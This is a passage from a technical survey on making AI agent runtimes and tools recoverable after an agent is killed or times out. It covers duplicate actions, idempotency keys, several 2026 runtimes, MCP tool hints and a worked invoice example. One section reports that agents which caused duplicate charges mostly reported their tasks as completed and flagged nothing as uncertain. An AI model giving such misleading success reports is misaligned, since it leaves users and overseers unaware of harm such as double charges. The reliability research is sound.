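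Li adopted these pairs and added late commits and redelivery. The much lower rates in LIMBO are consistent with Sun's result, because most of LIMBO's services have a read-back and the task tells the agent to act exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58 to 71 percent for late commits. The paired cases confirmed that the agents could not detect the hidden difference. Their first action after the timeout was the same in 87 percent of pairs, compared with 82 percent when Li ran the same case twice.

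*FinalityBench* (2026) applies the idea to payments. It has 45 pairs of payments. Four systems show the same data for both payments in a pair, but one will later settle and the other will fail. The best first move may be to wait in both cases.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) replays each decision in three possible situations: the request failed, it is still pending, or it succeeded but is not yet visible. This makes it possible to identify a retry that was unjustified even if it happened to do no harm. Prompt wording also affected one model's choice of key. Given a valid key and a useless one, GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, used the valid key every time.

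In another of their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, while in LIMBO it caused duplicates in 65 percent of late-commit episodes. The figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and settings differed, but an agent has many more chances to write in a long episode than in a single decision.

### Success reports and natural failures

LIMBO's agents rarely reported their mistakes. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate, and in 90 percent of these the agent reported the task as completed. In 80 percent it also listed no action as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

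Preventing duplicate actions does not by itself show whether an action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's tool-running program just after an action had taken effect. The program kept a log and the target system rejected repeats, but Xu had turned off the step that compares the log with the target's records. None of the 100 actions happened twice, but the program could not determine the outcome of any of them.

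Simulated services make these experiments possible because the experimenter has a complete record of what happened and can give every model the same fault. Simulations cannot show how often real services lose replies or act late. The 74 percent for redelivery mainly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes accept no key, and the results for waiting depend on the delays Li chose. LIMBO also leaves the agent running, so it does not test what happens after a hard kill. A kill could erase the timeout from the agent's history, and the restored agent would then have no error to prompt a check.

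Trofimov and Novikov studied naturally occurring failures in recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing blocks of code. If a block adds a product to a cart, creates an address and then fails while placing an order, the first two changes remain. In 13,988 runs, 1,897 blocks failed after at least one call that could change data. In 70.6 percent of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made the same calls again.

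Not every repeat does harm, so the researchers replayed a random sample of 200 failures and compared the apps' databases before and after. They could confirm a partial change and judge the result in 143 cases, and the agent's recovery was harmful in 30 of those. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate of harmful recovery at about 25 percent, with a range of 16 to 34 percent. One model accounted for more than half of the 143 cases, and nearly all involved a shopping app, so the rate could be quite different for other models or apps.

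Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated an effect, which an idempotency key could in principle have prevented. In four, the agent deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a cart the user had filled earlier. In the other six, it made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. None of the 30 agents had repaired the damage by the end of its run.

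## Can an agent's runtime repair a kill at any step?

An agent's runtime is its harness plus the storage and background services the harness relies on. A well-designed runtime can repair its own records after a kill at any step and can often restore the files the agent was working on. But it can't always determine whether an action at an outside service took place, because only that service has the evidence.

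### What to store before an action starts

Suppose an agent is about to file a support ticket. If the runtime stores the intended action durably before it contacts the ticket service, a kill can leave three situations, which *Agent libOS* treats differently:

| What recovery finds | What it can conclude | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No stored intention | The runtime never contacted the service | Nothing needs repair |
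| A stored intention, and proof that the request had not started | Nothing happened | Cancels the intention and releases anything reserved for it |
| A stored intention, and the request may have started | The ticket may or may not exist | Leaves the outcome unknown unless the service can supply evidence |

Under this rule, the process's death never counts as evidence that the action did not happen. Without the stored intention, recovery could not tell the first situation from the third.

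Joshi's harness works similarly. It logs each call that has side effects before the tool starts, and each result before showing it. After a kill, a call without a result gets the stand-in "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or the chat is blocked until a person resolves the matter. This gives a restored agent a reason to check, even if the kill erased the error message. The harness does not flush its records to disk, so a power cut may erase them. A call that never started also gets the "unknown" label, so the agent sometimes checks unnecessarily. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud machines and devices, also reuses completed results and does not automatically repeat actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

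Three other runtimes from 2026 add more elaborate recovery. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Meta, *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Amazon, and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one mainly from Chinese universities.

| Runtime | What it stores, and when | What recovery does | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
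| LogAct | Each intended action, before running it | A language model inspects the log and the surroundings, then finishes or reverses the work | How far the interrupted action got |
| L3M | Each event, and each action it is about to start | Ordinary code closes whatever was open | Whether an outside service acted |
| Cordon | File changes in a separate copy and outside actions in an outbox, until the task commits | Discards, completes or holds the work, depending on the stage it had reached | How far a running command got, and whether an action went out during release |

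### Asking the model to work out what happened

A database can finish or reverse an interrupted change using the information in its write-ahead log. An agent's action may be a program the model has just written, with no code to undo it. Durable execution frameworks have a related problem, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues, because they rely on a programmer to define the steps and any compensations in advance, whereas a model chooses an agent's steps as it goes. LogAct therefore logs the intended program and relies on the model to work out later how far the program got.

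LogAct divides an agent into separate processes that communicate through a durable log. One, the driver, calls the model and logs the action it proposes. Another, the executor, carries out approved actions and logs the results.

The driver can recover exactly because the log also contains the model's outputs. Replaying the log reproduces the original request, including details such as the reference number that changed when an agent paid Bob twice. An old driver may still be running when its replacement starts, so the new driver first logs an entry that puts it in charge. Every other process then ignores later requests from the old driver, much as a receiver rejects an outdated fencing token.

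Recovering the executor is harder, because rerunning an interrupted action could repeat its effects. LogAct instead proceeds as follows:

1. The restarted executor logs a special entry in place of the missing result.
2. The driver passes this entry to the model.
3. The model proposes actions that read the log and inspect the surroundings.
4. Based on what these return, it proposes actions to finish the work or reverse it. They go through the same logging and approval as any other action.

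In the recovery experiment, an agent had to compute a checksum for each of 2,000 folders. The researchers repeated the task until a run took too long, which happened on the eighth, and stopped that run after 1,184 folders. They told a second agent to read the first one's logged intentions, continue without repeating work if possible, and fix any obvious cause of slowness. The second agent counted the lines in the output file and found that 816 folders remained. After about half a minute of investigation, it replaced the slow part of the code and processed the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds.

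This task was easy to recover because every finished folder had left a line in a file, and computing a checksum twice does no harm. If the task had been to pay 2,000 suppliers, a payment in progress at the time of the kill might have left no record the second agent could read. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behaviour is hard to test, and that it is "difficult to offer a binary guarantee" that this kind of recovery will leave the system clean. They also note that an old executor may still be acting when the new one starts, so the new executor has to cut the old one off from the services it uses, or those services have to tolerate repeated requests.

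### Recovering with the same code that handles an interruption

L3M closes interrupted work without asking a model. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs, and it keeps each agent's log in Git. A single process, the sequencer, writes to the log. On each pass it does the following:

1. It records new events, such as an incoming message or a finished tool call.
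2. It computes from the log what has to happen next.
3. It stores those actions in the log.
4. It starts them.

If the process is killed at any instruction in this sequence, the next process runs the same passes over the same log. By a machine-checked theorem, starting up closes whatever the killed process left open exactly as an ordinary interruption would. L3M therefore has no separate procedure for resuming. This is close to Candea and Fox's "start = recover", with the advantage that the code for closing interrupted work also runs when nothing has crashed.

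Eisenach and colleagues say that this recovers the conversation but doesn't make outside services act exactly once, because a kill can still come between an effect and its record. The theorem applies to a model of the sequencer, and its guarantees for a real run depend on unproved parts such as the operating system and the code that contacts other services. Their experiments measured how many tasks agents completed and the cost of reviewing their actions, but not recovery from kills.

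L3M also saves a file's contents before a file tool overwrites them, and it can restore them when somebody rewinds the agent to an earlier turn. It cannot undo a web request that has already been sent.

A background service restarts sleeping L3M agents when a message arrives or a timer fires, so killing an agent's process does not end its work. An operator ends the work by retiring the agent. L3M then removes the agent's working directory and deletes the record of its permissions, so that nothing can run as that agent again. It also retires any child agents, starting with the most distant descendants, and keeps the logs. Within L3M, retirement serves as both a stop record and a withdrawal of authority, but a request that an outside service has already accepted may still take effect.

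A retired agent also can't check on such a request. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) separates permission to carry out an action from permission to find out its outcome. An operator could then withdraw a killed agent's permission to act and give a cleanup program permission to check the outcome.

### Holding effects back until the task commits

Cordon reduces the number of steps at which a kill can do harm. It applies an agent's file changes to a separate copy, called the shadow state, and the agent reads from that copy so that it sees its own changes. Cordon holds emails and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks the changes and actions together, then either discards them or commits them by moving the changes into the real workspace and releasing the actions.

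| Stage at the kill | What recovery does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that anything ran | Discards the work |
| Running commands, with a partial record | Asks for a manual review, because it cannot tell how far a command got |
| Checking the task before the commit | Checks again |
| Committing the file changes | Compares the files with a list saved beforehand, then finishes if they match and rolls back if they do not |
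| Releasing outside actions | Keeps unsent actions waiting, and resends a dispatched one only with evidence that the earlier attempt failed |

A kill during release can still leave the outcome unclear, because it can come after an email is sent but before the runtime records the send. Cordon attaches an idempotency key to each action, but this solves the problem only if the receiver uses the key to reject duplicates. Otherwise, Cordon leaves the uncertain action for somebody to audit or compensate. If the outbox held several actions, some may have gone out while others are still waiting.

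Chen and colleagues tested rollback on five scripted failures, with 15 trials in all and no calls to a language model.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median differences left in the files | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git's restore command | 10.99 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git's reset and clean commands | 21.74 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

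Git's restore command left untracked files behind. Cleaning removed them in most trials, but Git did not restore file permissions that a failed step had changed. The trials show that Cordon can reverse a bad step, but they do not test its rules for recovering after it is killed, because it was running throughout.

Holding back every outside action works for an email at the end of a task, but not for a booking whose reference number the agent needs for its next step. Atomix (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles actions differently depending on whether it can reverse them. It makes a refundable hotel booking immediately and cancels it if the task fails. It holds an email until the task commits, and meanwhile returns a message to the agent that the email is queued.

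The researchers compared methods on 500 emails that should never have gone out, for example because a later step had failed.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 of 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 of 500 |

Holding emails back has a clear advantage here, but Atomix did only slightly better than checkpoints in a test of ordinary recovery. When each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 simulated customer-service tasks without leaving errors behind, and checkpoints completed 16. Most of the other methods completed two or fewer.

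A task with two irreversible actions can still stop halfway. If Atomix sends an email and a bank transfer then fails permanently, Atomix stops and records which action went out. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no runtime can prevent this by itself, because an email server and a bank have no way to commit together. They do not claim that Atomix carries out each action exactly once across crashes, and they checked its protection against duplicates after a crash only with small tests of individual parts of the code.

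### Returning to an earlier state

Some runtimes roll back mainly to correct an agent's mistakes. AgentRewind, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), saves the conversation and workspace files together each time the model makes a decision, so a restored agent's history matches its files. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint, summarizes what it has learned and continues from that checkpoint. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised the success rates of both models tested.

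AgentRewind cannot undo network requests. It does not repeat requests made before the chosen checkpoint, because it takes their results from its log. Requests made after the checkpoint disappear from the restored conversation, although their effects remain. The agent may include a warning about them in its summary, but a killed agent cannot write one.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) presents ACID-Agent, a data-analysis agent that works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. It keeps a cycle's work only if validation succeeds. Otherwise, it removes the failed attempt from the workspace and the model's memory, then tries again. On 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for Claude Code running the same model. With failed attempts left in place, ACID-Agent's score in one subject area fell from 90.0 to 78.3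 percent. These experiments measured the quality of the agent's work and did not test recovery from kills.

Rollback was the rarest capability in a survey of long-running agents, *Always-On Agents* (2026), and undoing effects in outside systems was rarer still.

### Why suppressing duplicates is not recovery

Xu tested kills more directly by crashing a runtime at chosen points and comparing its records with what had actually happened. Xu replayed the same 96 replies, which two language models had given in 24 constructed cases, in every version of the runtime, so that a model's choices could not affect the comparison. The actions added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or changed a case's state. A separate record showed which actions had reached the target database.

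There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, covering ten classes of fault:

- an action without valid permission;
- a crash after the runtime had reserved an action in its ledger;
- a crash just before the effect;
- a crash just after the effect;
- a lost or delayed reply;
- a failure to store evidence of the action;
- a failure to complete the ledger entry;
- a pause or forced stop;
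- a repeated request;
- tampering with the evidence.

The full runtime records an action in its ledger before sending it, and the target uses an idempotency key to reject repeats. After a crash, the runtime looks for stored evidence of the outcome or queries the target, a step called reconciliation. Xu also tested versions without some of these parts, and three simpler runtimes that had neither a ledger nor protection against repeats. The counts were the same on every platform except where noted below.

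| Version | Actions that took effect more than once | Effects without a final record in the runtime | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 300 of 300 |
| Without the ledger functions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 200 of 300 |
| With the ledger, without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Each of the three simpler runtimes | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | No recovery procedure |

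The denominators differ because each measure applies only to certain faults. The result of 0 recoveries in 100 trials comes from a later test with lost and delayed replies on Linux. On Windows, one of those 100 trials produced no result, and the other 99 followed the same pattern.

The later test also shows why the simpler runtimes did not duplicate every action. Every repeated alert or ticket update took effect twice, but no repeated state change did, because the target applied state changes as conditional writes.

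The version without reconciliation duplicated nothing, but it could not determine the outcome of any action when a crash followed the action's effect. To continue after a kill, the runtime needs to know whether the action happened. If the ticket exists, the model needs its number for the next step, and if it does not, the runtime has to send the request. The target's duplicate check prevents a second ticket, but it provides this information only if the runtime contacts the target again. When a request arrived for an unfinished action, this version only reported the outcome as ambiguous.

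Without the ledger, the target still rejected repeats, but the runtime had no final record of any of the 170 effects, and a third of the recoveries failed. Xu removed several ledger functions at once, so the experiment does not show which of them were necessary.

These recoveries took place under favourable conditions. The target was a local database that Xu controlled, and it supported both idempotency keys and queries. None of the ten faults made a request take effect after recovery had queried the target, the situation that caused so many duplicates in LIMBO. The crashes killed processes on a single machine, and none involved a real power cut.

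Switching to another supplier's durable runtime may not help if the target service offers less support for recovery. Marla and Bhatnagar ran 168 combinations of event sequence, service behaviour and recovery policy on both LangGraph and Temporal, with no language model making decisions. The outcomes they checked were identical on both systems in every case.

### What durable records cost

Xu's full runtime ran at about one-seventh of the simplest version's speed, handling 42 actions per second instead of 319 on Linux and 3 instead of 21 on Windows. A version that durably stored only permissions and an ordinary log ran at about half the simplest version's speed. For each action, the full runtime typically needed four more database transactions and about 10 kilobytes more storage than the simplest version.

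The slowdown matters less to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. On Windows, the full runtime added 91 milliseconds to the median time per action. Each model call in LogAct's recovery experiment took five to nine seconds, so this would add only 1 or 2 percent. The delay would be more noticeable for the slowest actions, because the 95th percentile rose by 1.3 seconds. An agent that makes hundreds of quick tool calls from one piece of code would also lose more time.

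Storage need not be a problem either. LogAct wrote about 80 kilobytes during a 30-second task, and 70 of those were the agent's standing instructions. Cordon does more work, because it copies the workspace before running a command and checks the whole task before committing. The copying and checking took 22 to 23 percent of the measured time in its main tests, excluding time spent waiting for approval.

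L3M's results are harder to interpret because its comparison with Claude Code does not isolate the effect of keeping durable records. On 37 programming and system tasks with three attempts each, L3M had a success rate of 41.7 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for Claude Code using the same model. L3M also used about 70 percent more tokens per successful attempt. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to a harness they have not yet tuned.

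Strict record-keeping can also leave finished work marked as unfinished. Xu's full runtime does not mark an action complete until it has written the evidence to storage, and when Xu made these writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In at least 25 trials, the action had taken effect exactly once, but the runtime had not recorded it as complete. A designer could let the runtime continue without the evidence, but it might then have to rely on querying the target after a crash.

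## How should tools be designed so that killing the agent is harmless?

After an agent is killed, its runtime can safely repeat a request or find out what happened to it only if the tool supports doing so. That support is part of the tool contract, which is the tool owner's promises about repeats, status queries, delays and undo. Many tools are thin wrappers around another company's service, so their designers can keep some of these promises only with that company's help.

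### Rules for the interface

| Rule | Example | Kill it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Take the wanted result, not the change | "Set invoice 17 to paid" instead of "add a payment of 100" | After the change but before the harness records it, if the task resumes |
| Take one key per intended action, fixed by the harness | Every attempt to charge for invoice 17 carries the same key | The same, if the restored model also words its request differently |
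| Answer status queries by key, including for work in progress | "Received, not yet finished" | While the request is waiting in a queue |
| Separate preparing from committing | Reserve 100 on a card, then collect it | Between two steps of a task |
| Let prepared things expire | The reservation lapses after a day | The same, if nobody resumes the task |
| Tie background work to a lease | A cluster job stops when the harness stops renewing it | After the job has started, if nobody resumes the task |
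| Publish the undo action and the longest delay | "Refundable for 30 days; takes effect within two minutes or never" | Any kill after which a separate cleanup program has to take over |

A tool's name doesn't show whether it follows the first rule. In slides for a developers' conference, Munjal describes a tool called "ensure_user", which seemed to do little more than check that an account existed. But it also replaced the account's API key (the password other programs use) on every call, so three retries locked out three integrations.

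The harness should set the idempotency key, because a restored model may generate a new one. The harness generates a key for each tool call the model writes and saves the key with the call before sending the request. After a kill, it resends the saved call with the same key, without querying the model. In LIMBO, keys prevented most duplicates even when the agent wasn't killed.

A tool's reply to a repeated request should also show that the request is a repeat. Ad Context Protocol's *Module adcp.server.idempotency* documents a server library for programs that trade advertising. The library marks a stored reply as "replayed" when it returns it.

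A status query cannot see a request that is still crossing the network. A tool can close this gap with a command that cancels by key and also accepts keys the server has never received:

- If the action has taken effect, the server returns its reference.
- If the action is under way, the server reports that.
- If the server has never received the key, it stores the key as cancelled and rejects the original request if it arrives later.

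Cancelling a request's key lets a cleanup program rule out a late commit without waiting out the longest possible delay. The server has to keep cancelled keys for longer than any request can be delayed.

Leases matter most for work that costs money while it runs. Suppose an agent starts a cluster job at 40 dollars an hour, and an operator kills the agent for good at 6 p.m. on Friday. If nobody finds the job until 9 a.m. on Monday, it will have cost 2,520 dollars since the kill. With a ten-minute lease, it would have cost at most 7 dollars after the kill. The harness has to renew the lease itself, because the model may spend hours waiting for a person's approval.

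### What the Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a developer attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, as the project described in a March 2026 post.

| Hint | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
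| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but many servers omit the hints, and some clients apply the defaults more strictly than others. Clients also have to treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, since a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

Even accurate hints leave much of the tool contract unspecified. A developer can correctly label an email tool non-destructive because sending an email only adds something, but nobody can undo it. The idempotent hint only covers repeated calls with the same arguments, and a restored model may use different ones. It also doesn't show whether a repeated call could overwrite a change someone else made in the meantime.

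Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists the standard fields of a tool's definition. None of them marks an argument as an idempotency key or gives the key's lifetime, the longest delay or the undo action. A developer can put this information in the free-text description for the model to read, but the harness cannot reliably act on free text. The developer can also add custom metadata fields, but ready-made clients ignore fields they do not recognise. The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency, which developers may overlook entirely.

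The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made idempotency keys more important. According to the project's *Key Changes* (2026), it removed a feature that let clients reconnect and receive missed messages. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client now has to resend the call with a new request ID, so the server cannot use that ID to recognise the repeat. According to the release announcement, any copy of a server can now handle any request without shared storage. A tool that honours keys still needs shared storage, because a repeat may reach a different copy from the original.

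MCP's closest equivalent to a status query is the task number that a server can return for a long job. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) requires the server to store the task durably before it returns the number. But the server chooses the number. If the client is killed before saving it, it cannot find the task after restarting, because the new version removed the command that listed tasks. The designers removed that command because many servers cannot tell which tasks belong to which caller. A client could avoid the problem if the protocol let it choose the number and save it before sending the request. The server also decides for each call whether to create a task, so an agent cannot count on having one to query.

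For data that lasts between calls, such as a shopping cart, the server returns a handle, an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that MCP has no session timeout and no automatic cleanup when a client disconnects, so a killed agent's cart stays until the server's owner deletes it. MCP's guidance is to state the handle's lifetime in the tool's description and to return a clear error once it has expired, so that the model can create a new one. That works for an abandoned cart, but an expired payment handle might also mean that the payment went through and the server later deleted the record. A model that then created a new one would pay again, so the error should indicate whether the payment went through.

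In March 2026, the project was reviewing five proposals for new hints, several of them about trust, secrets and unsafe output. Its post suggests asking whether each is a hint or a contract. If a proposed hint is useful only when it is true, it is a contract and belongs in the runtime, the transport or the authorization system. By this standard, a promise to honour idempotency keys is a contract. A developer can check it in a sandbox by cutting the connection after a request and resending the request with the same key.

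### Working in a copy

An agent can also work on a private copy, as it does under Cordon, and merge the finished result in one step. If the agent is killed before the merge, the original stays intact whether or not anybody resumes the task. Programmers already do this with Git branches, but a branch contains only the files that Git tracks, so it can miss, for example, packages that a shell command has installed.

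Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe BranchFS, a file system whose branches cover every file in a workspace:

1. BranchFS creates a branch as an empty layer over the original files, which become read-only.
2. When the agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the layer. It records deletions there too.
3. If the work succeeds, BranchFS applies the deletions to the original and copies the changed files over. It then raises a version counter, which invalidates any other branches of the same original.
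4. If the work fails, BranchFS discards the layer.

Creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds, whatever the size of the original, and merging a few small changes took less than a millisecond. The version counter also works like a fencing token. If an old agent is still running after its replacement has merged, the old agent's merge fails.

Killing the agent before a merge is harmless, but recovery is harder if the file system is killed during one. A power cut between the deletions and the copying could leave the original half merged, so the merge needs a log or a single final switch. An abandoned branch can also keep the original read-only, so branches need leases like any other background resource. Child processes can leave the group Linux placed them in and survive when an operator kills that group. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call that would end every process in a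 branch together.

Some database services can make a similar branch of a whole database. Merging is harder because customers keep using the original, and copying the agent's values back would erase their changes, much as the bank program restored by CRIU erased a deposit. The merge has to compare version numbers and reject conflicting changes, or somebody has to freeze the original. Freezing suits a workspace that one agent uses, but not a bank's live accounts.

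*Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (2025) compared six ways of saving and restoring an agent's environment. It found general tools such as CRIU too slow even in isolated tests, and unsuitable when agents share files, connections and cloud services with other users. Branching files and databases also doesn't stop network requests from being sent.

### Undoing an action afterwards

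Other designs let the agent act on the real system and undo the action if it proves wrong. *GoEX* (2024), an early example, is a runtime that lets users check the effects of a model's actions afterwards and undo them. It also limits the damage those actions can cause, since some cannot be undone. STRATUS, a 2025 system of AI agents that repair cloud services, treats each attempted repair as a transaction and undoes it if the service gets worse.

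Undo protects against a kill only if something other than the agent can carry it out. Unlike edits to a private copy, which leave the original unchanged, changes that rely on undo stay in place after a permanent kill until another program reverses them. The runtime should therefore save each undo action before the action it reverses begins, in a form that a cleanup program can run without a model.

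Undoing too much can also do harm. Suppose an agent has scheduled two meetings, a caterer has confirmed an order for the first, and the second then fails. If the runtime restores a checkpoint from before both meetings, the first disappears from the agent's history but the caterer still delivers. *DART* (2026) presents a runtime that identifies which part of the task failed and returns that part to the latest checkpoint that leaves committed later work intact. In the decisive test of this kind, LangGraph's built-in restore failed and DART succeeded. Zhuang and colleagues point out that DART requires a task with an explicit structure and defined recovery points, so it is less suitable for an agent that decides its steps as it goes.

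### One invoice, killed at every step

Suppose a customer owes 100 on invoice 17. An agent must charge the customer's card, update the invoice and email a receipt. Its tools are "charge 100", "add a payment of 100 to the invoice" and "send this email", and none accepts an idempotency key. The harness saves each reply before the next call, and after a restart the agent repeats any call that has no saved reply. Every request that leaves the agent eventually takes effect.

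| Moment of the kill | Killed, then resumed | Killed for good |
|---|---|---|
| Before the charge request | Correct | Nothing has happened; the customer still owes 100 |
| Charge requested, reply not saved | The customer pays twice | The customer pays, perhaps after the stop; the invoice still shows 100 due |
| Charge saved, invoice request not sent | Correct | The same: paid, but the invoice shows 100 due |
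| Invoice update requested, reply not saved | The invoice shows 200 paid | The accounts are right, but there is no receipt |
| Invoice update saved, email not sent | Correct | No receipt |
| Email requested, reply not saved | Two receipts | Correct |
| Email saved | Correct | Correct |

The outcome is wrong at three of the seven points if the agent resumes and at four if it does not. A permanent kill in the second or third row is worst for the customer, who may get a reminder for an invoice that is already paid.

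The redesigned tools divide the work differently:

1. The agent asks the payment service to reserve 100 on the card, using a key that the harness has saved. The reservation lapses after a day.
2. The agent calls a tool that settles invoice 17 with this reservation. In one database transaction, the tool marks the invoice "payment in progress" and puts an order to collect the money in an outbox.
3. A relay, running separately from the agent, collects the money with a key stored in the outbox. In a second transaction, it marks the invoice as paid and queues the receipt.
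4. The relay sends the receipt.

| Moment of the kill | Killed, then resumed | Killed for good |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, before the reservation request | Correct | Nothing has happened; the customer still owes 100 |
| Agent, reservation requested, reply not saved | The repeat returns the same reservation | The customer cannot spend the 100 for up to a day; then the reservation lapses |
| Agent, reservation saved, settlement not requested | Correct; after more than a day, the agent needs a new reservation | The same: the reservation lapses |
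| Agent, settlement requested, reply not saved | The repeat finds the invoice in progress and changes nothing | The relay finishes the task |
| Agent, settlement saved | Correct | The relay finishes the task |
| Relay, money collected, not yet recorded | The repeat uses the same key, so the customer pays once | The customer has paid, but the invoice stays "in progress" |
| Relay, receipt sent, not yet recorded | Two receipts, unless the email service accepts keys | The customer has everything; the outbox still lists the receipt |

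Killing the agent can no longer cause a double payment or a wrong invoice. At worst, it leaves a reservation that blocks 100 of the customer's money for a day. But the relay now has to be restarted after every kill, so the redesign has moved the problem from an unpredictable agent to a short, deterministic program. If the collection fails because the customer has closed the card, the relay marks the invoice as due again and alerts a person. No receipt goes out, because the relay queues it only after collecting the money.

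The fourth row may still surprise an operator, because the charge can go through after the agent is killed if the settlement request is already in transit. The accounts will be right, but the operator may have wanted no charge. To prevent the charge, the operator has to make the billing tool reject the agent's credentials before the request arrives, or cancel the outbox order before the relay acts on it.

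### Effects that no interface makes harmless

An email service without idempotency keys treats each request as a new message, so a retry can still send a duplicate receipt. The tool's designer can limit the harm by putting the receipt number in the subject line, so the customer recognises the second copy. If a sent message contains an error, the only remedy is to send a correction.

Physical actions raise similar problems. A tool that dispenses a chemical should take the command "bring the total for batch 12 to 5 ml" rather than "dispense 5 ml", because repeating the second command would dispense 10 ml in total. The first is safer if the dispenser keeps a durable count. But if the power fails while the liquid is flowing, the count may not match what is in the beaker, so somebody has to measure it. A device that can measure the contents itself can correct the difference, but it cannot remove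 liquid that has already reacted.

Some outside services offer neither idempotency keys nor a way to check a request's status. A tool's designer can put a program with its own log in front of such a service, but a kill can still come after the request takes effect and before the program logs it. If the request was to send a receipt, it is usually better to repeat it, but if it was to make a payment, it is safer to stop and ask a person. Including a reference such as "invoice 17" in the payment's text field helps that person find the payment on a bank statement.

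### What the redesign costs

In the invoice example, the payment service receives two requests instead of one, and the receipt goes out only after the relay has processed the order. A relay that checks its outbox once a second delays each of the two orders by up to a second. The company also has to run, monitor and restart the relay. Recording actions durably also slows the agent's runtime, as it did in Xu's tests.

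Service owners bear much of the burden. They have to store keys where every copy of the server can check them, add status queries, and delete expired reservations and jobs. If a service receives 1,000 writes a second and stores a kilobyte for each key and its reply, it needs about 86 gigabytes to keep them for 24 hours and 2.6 terabytes to keep them for 30 days. Deleting keys sooner saves space but leaves less time to resume a killed task safely. Chang and McCaffrey acknowledge that MCP's requirement to store a task before returning its number also slows some servers.

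Publishing a maximum delay may require the largest change. To promise that a request will take effect within two minutes or not at all, the owner must ensure that every queue and worker behind the service discards older requests. If the work passes through another company, that company has to enforce the same limit.

An agent's developer alone can save keys, use an outbox and put irreversible steps last. The payment company or email service has to provide reservations, durable keys and reliable status queries. Payment companies have had reason to offer keys for years, because ordinary programs also lose replies. Services that people mostly use by hand have had less reason, because a person can check the screen after an error before clicking again.
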